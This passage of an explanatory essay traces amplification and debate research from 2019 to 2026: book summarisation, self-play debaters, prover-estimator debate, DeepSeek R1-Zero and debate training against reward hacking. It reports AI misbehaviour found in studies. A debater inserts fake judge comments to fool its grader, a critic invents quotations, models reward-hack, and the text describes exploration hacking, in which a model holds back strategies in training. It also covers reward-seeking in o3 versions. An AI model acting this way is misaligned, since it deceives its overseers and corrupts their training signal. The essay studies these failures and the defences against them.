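Copying did make the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 for each source and found no false statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries, compared with six from each source for GPT-2. But they suspected that the people doing the comparisons had checked mainly for copying, which is quick. The task was also ambiguous. When two of the researchers judged the same sets of four Reddit summaries, they chose the same one only 61% of the time.

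Ziegler and colleagues presented this work as a step towards amplification and debate, because both require people and models to communicate, and people express complex ideas in natural language. They thought language models were still "unlikely to be ready for these tasks in their full generality", but mentioned one early sign of progress, an experiment in which Perez and colleagues improved a question-answering system by having debaters quote from a source text.

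### Summarising books piece by piece

In 2021, OpenAI applied amplification's idea of decomposition to a real task in English. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Christiano co-managed the team. The largest model had 175 billion parameters, more than 200 times as many as the GPT-2 model of 2019.

A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, or perhaps 450 words, and the model summarises each one. The program then joins these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarises each group. This continues until one summary is left. An average book has about 200 passages and 20 summaries at the next level, and usually needs two more levels after that.

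People first wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries. The researchers trained a scoring model on those comparisons and used reinforcement learning, much as in 2019. Above the lowest level, people worked from the model's summaries of the parts and did not read the book. The 2018 paper calls this arrangement Amplify^H(X). It saved time because reading a whole book took a person more than 12 hours and summarising it took another hour, together over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks.

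| Part of the loop | Amplification paper, 2018 | Book summaries, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random | GPT-3 |
| Who splits the task | H, later imitated by H′ | A fixed program |
| Who combines the parts | H, later imitated by H′ | The model, after learning from people's summaries and comparisons |
| What saves human time | H′, which predicts H's next step | A scoring model, which predicts people's preferences |
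| How the model learns | Supervised learning on combined answers | Supervised learning on people's summaries, then reinforcement learning |
| Order of training | All levels together | Passages first, then higher levels when the researchers judged the model ready |
| Human data | 6,000 to 24,000 calls to a program standing in for H | About 100,000 summaries and comparisons |
| After training | One call per question | The whole tree for every book |

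Apart from starting with a pretrained model, the project departed most from the 2018 design by leaving out distillation, as the last row shows. Wu and colleagues never trained the model to summarise a chapter without summarising its passages first, so after training it still needs more than 220 calls for an average book.

They left distillation out for practical reasons. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, while the novels in the training set averaged more than 100,000 words. Most of the computation also went into summarising passages, so they thought a single model for the whole book would not save much. Keeping the tree also lets a reader who doubts a statement in the final summary trace it back to the passage it came from, which X's one-call answers in the 2018 design would not have allowed.

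The loop did not need repeated distillation here because the task is nearly the same at every level. When the researchers trained the model only on the opening passages of books and the first summary that combined them, it summarised whole books about as well as a model trained on every level. In the permutation experiment, by contrast, X could not learn 13th powers until it had learned sixth powers. GPT-3 could already read and write at every level of the tree, so it had much less to learn from the bottom up.

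Errors still accumulated, and people rated the summaries of full books lower than the results of any single step. Training on the higher levels was also difficult, and the last 175-billion-parameter model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues did not know why. People may have agreed less about which summary was better when working from confusing summaries, but Wu and colleagues could not rule out a bug.

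For the final test, people read 40 popular books published in 2020, after GPT-3's training data ended, and rated summaries from one to seven. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a six and more than 15% received a five, but on average its summaries were much worse than human ones. Many of the model's read like lists of events. Given only the passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, the model summarized it as a marriage proposal. A love affair that builds through small hints may also be missing from the summary, because no single hint is important enough to include.

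These failures bear on amplification's key assumption, that people can divide a task into parts that make sense separately. A fixed program is a poor substitute for H here, because H could have asked what the hand was for. Wu and colleagues describe their method as a version of iterated amplification with a fixed decomposition, and leave open whether a model could learn to decompose hard real tasks.

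The project also compared training by imitation alone with training by imitation plus reward. For a smaller model summarizing single passages, 10,000 human summaries plus 10,000 comparisons gave better results than 20,000 human summaries. People took about two minutes to compare two summaries and six and a half minutes to write one. Once the model wrote reasonably well, improving it by reward therefore took much less human time than further imitation.

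### Training debaters by self-play

Debate took longer to reach this stage. The 2018 paper offered no way to keep two untrained debaters from exchanging meaningless symbols. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael avoided this problem by starting from Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, which could already follow instructions. They first fine-tuned it on transcripts of debates between people and between copies of GPT-4. Irving and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that debaters might learn from human statements in this way.

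The debates were about short stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Each debater defended an assigned answer to a multiple-choice question and could show the judge quotations. The judge was a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier debate experiments.

The self-play worked by branching. Whenever the debater in training had to speak, the program generated two speeches and continued the debate from each. With two turns per debate, this gave four endings. The reward *r* for a speech was the judge's average confidence in the debater's answer at the endings that followed from it. The model then learned to prefer one speech, *y₀*, to the other, *y₁*, with a probability that depended on the difference:

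$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-7\,(r(y_0) - r(y_1))}}$$

If one speech led to an average confidence of 80% and the other to 60%, the target was to prefer the first about 80% of the time. Each of the two rounds added 7,512 pairs of speeches, and no person judged any of them.

During training, the model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. The researchers never rewarded the debaters for making the judge more accurate. When they trained a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent, it also became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy did not improve. A 2023 project by Radhakrishnan had also trained models to debate, but had not made the judge significantly more accurate.

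This result supports debate, but it hardly tests the claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, and 75% after reading two one-sided cases whose writers had not seen each other's arguments. Debates with a single turn, in which nobody could reply, worked as well as debates with two. Arnesen and colleagues concluded that the judge benefited mostly from seeing evidence for both answers. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as they had before training.

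### What the debate proposals of 2025 assume

The 2018 guarantee for debate assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption too strong. Without it, a dishonest debater can win by making an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

Suppose a number is the product of two enormous primes, and Alice claims in a debate with Bob that it is prime. Both debaters can use a fast test to find out that she is wrong. But Alice divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob can't say which without finding a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time for numbers of that size.

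In the new protocol, Bob gives each of Alice's claims a probability instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks one claim and says whether his figure is too high or too low. She gains points in proportion to his error if she is right about the direction, and loses points if she is wrong. Suppose she makes four claims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim 75%. If Alice picks a claim at random and says 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 points in three cases out of four and loses 0.75 in the fourth, so on average she gains nothing.

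In this protocol, an honest Alice needs an argument that does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities, so some correct arguments will fail. Bob also needs more computation as the number of claims per round grows. One factor in the bound on his work rises from 64 with two claims to 4,096 with four. An early version of the main theorem contained an error in its definition of a stable argument. Three other researchers found and corrected the error, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026.

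Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat each debater as a choice from a set of possible strategies, such as all language models of a certain size, and do not specify starting weights. They assume that the set contains one strategy that can correctly answer every claim in the honest argument, and that training reaches an equilibrium. The theory would therefore apply to a random start as well as a pretrained one, but it doesn't explain how training would get from either to a good debater.

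*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which Irving also co-wrote, outlines the argument a developer might make that an AI research assistant is safe because debate has trained it to be honest. The developer would start with a language model pretrained to predict text and then fine-tune it through debate. The researchers do not think anyone can make this argument convincingly yet, partly because it is still unclear whether debate works when the debaters have limited computing power.

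Starting from a capable model solves the language problem but makes another one more serious, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. A model might avoid trying certain strategies in training so that training does not reinforce them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from finding out about it. A network with random weights could hardly do this at the start, because it has no information about what training will reward, but a pretrained model's data may have included descriptions of how developers train models like it.

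The safety argument therefore needs evidence that the debaters are not holding back. Buhl and colleagues suggest, for instance, freezing Alice and training Bob further. If Alice's reward does not fall much, that is evidence she was not holding back. They say nobody currently knows how to get a reliable guarantee. They also want debate training to continue while the system is in use, whereas Irving and colleagues imagined in 2018 that a trained system could simply give its answer.

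### How the meaning of "zero" changed

AlphaGo Zero, which both 2018 designs were modeled on, started from random weights and learned from no human games. "Zero" has a narrower meaning in the name of R1-Zero, a 2025 language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero wasn't trained on human demonstrations of reasoning before reinforcement learning. But it started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had already learned from a huge amount of text, mostly in English and Chinese.

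The training itself resembles AlphaGo Zero's in having an outside objective. The model attempts mathematics, programming and logic problems, and a program checks its final answers. For each problem the model writes 16 attempts, and each attempt's reward *rᵢ* counts relative to the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If four attempts are right and 12 are wrong, each right one gets a value of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6 (ignoring a separate reward for correct formatting). Training makes attempts with high values more likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

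The pretrained base is therefore essential. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 15.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. At that rate, a group of 16 attempts would include at least one right answer about 93% of the time. A network with random weights would write random symbols and almost never produce a right answer. AlphaGo Zero could start from random weights because one player wins each game of Go even when both play randomly.

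R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the competition problems after 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million attempts, slightly more than the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. Its solutions grew longer during training, and it began to check its own work without having been given demonstrations of how to do so. It also mixed English and Chinese in the same solution. To fix this and make the model useful for other tasks, DeepSeek trained a second model, R1, this time starting with several thousand demonstrations.

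DeepSeek also distilled R1 into several smaller models, which still write out long chains of reasoning. This differs from distillation in amplification because it passes an ability from a large network to a small one and keeps most of the intermediate steps.

A program could check R1-Zero's answers, so R1-Zero does not show that amplification or debate works. Debate is supposed to help with tasks that have no such check. For those tasks, DeepSeek gave R1 a reward from models trained to predict which answers are helpful and safe. It used this reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because longer use led to reward hacking, in which the model exploits mistakes in the reward.

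### Debate training in 2026

Google DeepMind tested whether debate could prevent reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, gave the rewards and stayed fixed during training. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

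In the debate version, the same network solved the problem as Alice and criticised the solution as Bob. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. In the version without debate, the judge saw only Alice's solution.

| | Proposal of 2018 | Llama 3 debaters, 2024 | Gemini debaters, 2026 |
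|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random | Pretrained, then trained to follow instructions | Pretrained, then fine-tuned on examples |
| How the model learns its role | Self-play | Transcripts of earlier debates, then self-play | Written instructions, then self-play |
| Positions | Each debater chooses an answer | The researchers assign the answers | Alice chooses an answer and Bob attacks it |
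| Judge | A person, or a model of one | GPT-4, fine-tuned on human verdicts | A smaller Gemini model |
| Human verdicts on the new debates | A sample | None | None |

Without debate, Alice soon learned to fool the judge, and her reward kept rising while her answers got worse. She inserted comments that seemed to come from the judge or from Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its verdicts became less and less accurate.

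With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and Alice's accuracy did not fall after its peak. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without debate. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability is more important than the two extra points, because on a task where nobody knows the right answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

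Irving and colleagues had worried in 2018 about a cycle of honesty and lying. Kenton and colleagues looked for it by matching each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice and Bob both improved at first and then levelled off, with no clear sign of cycling.

But Bob did not become the honest critic that the 2018 paper hoped for. His instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. But he earned points only when the judge ruled against Alice, so he gradually stopped conceding and began to quibble about the wording of problems. In preliminary runs with no length limit, he won almost every debate by writing longer and longer critiques, which the judge favoured. Debate worked only after the researchers limited him to 150 words. They think that without such restrictions, debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge.

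Another experiment by Wells and colleagues had a similar problem. According to Kenton and colleagues, the answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

Letting Alice reply to Bob made no difference with the standard judge. But when the researchers prevented the judge from reasoning before its verdict, Bob began to invent quotations and the judge often believed him. Giving Alice a reply then brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the standard judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which did not train its debaters, found that replies added no measurable benefit and that almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement.

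Kenton and colleagues also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overcame this instruction, and Alice ended up about as accurate as before, apparently because it was easier to win by solving the problem than by defending a mistake. This is some evidence that the rules of debate can outweigh a bad starting tendency. They call the test relatively mild. Training can easily undo an instruction to be wrong because the model doesn't try to protect that behavior, whereas a model that was exploration hacking would.

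### Distilling by reward

Most of these systems learned from reward for at least part of their training, as Christiano and colleagues had expected in 2018 for many applications. A model trained this way might aim for the grader's approval instead of what the grader is supposed to measure. Kenton and colleagues saw behaviour of this kind, but behaviour alone does not show what a model is aiming for. A model that aims for what the user wants could also please the grader, if it predicts that the grader wants the same thing.

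In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

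In amplification with reward, the grader would be a person working with copies of the agent, so an agent that pursued a good grade for its own sake would exploit whatever that team failed to notice. The o3 experiment used one training run with an ordinary grader, so it can't show how strong the effect would be when the grader improves along with the agent.
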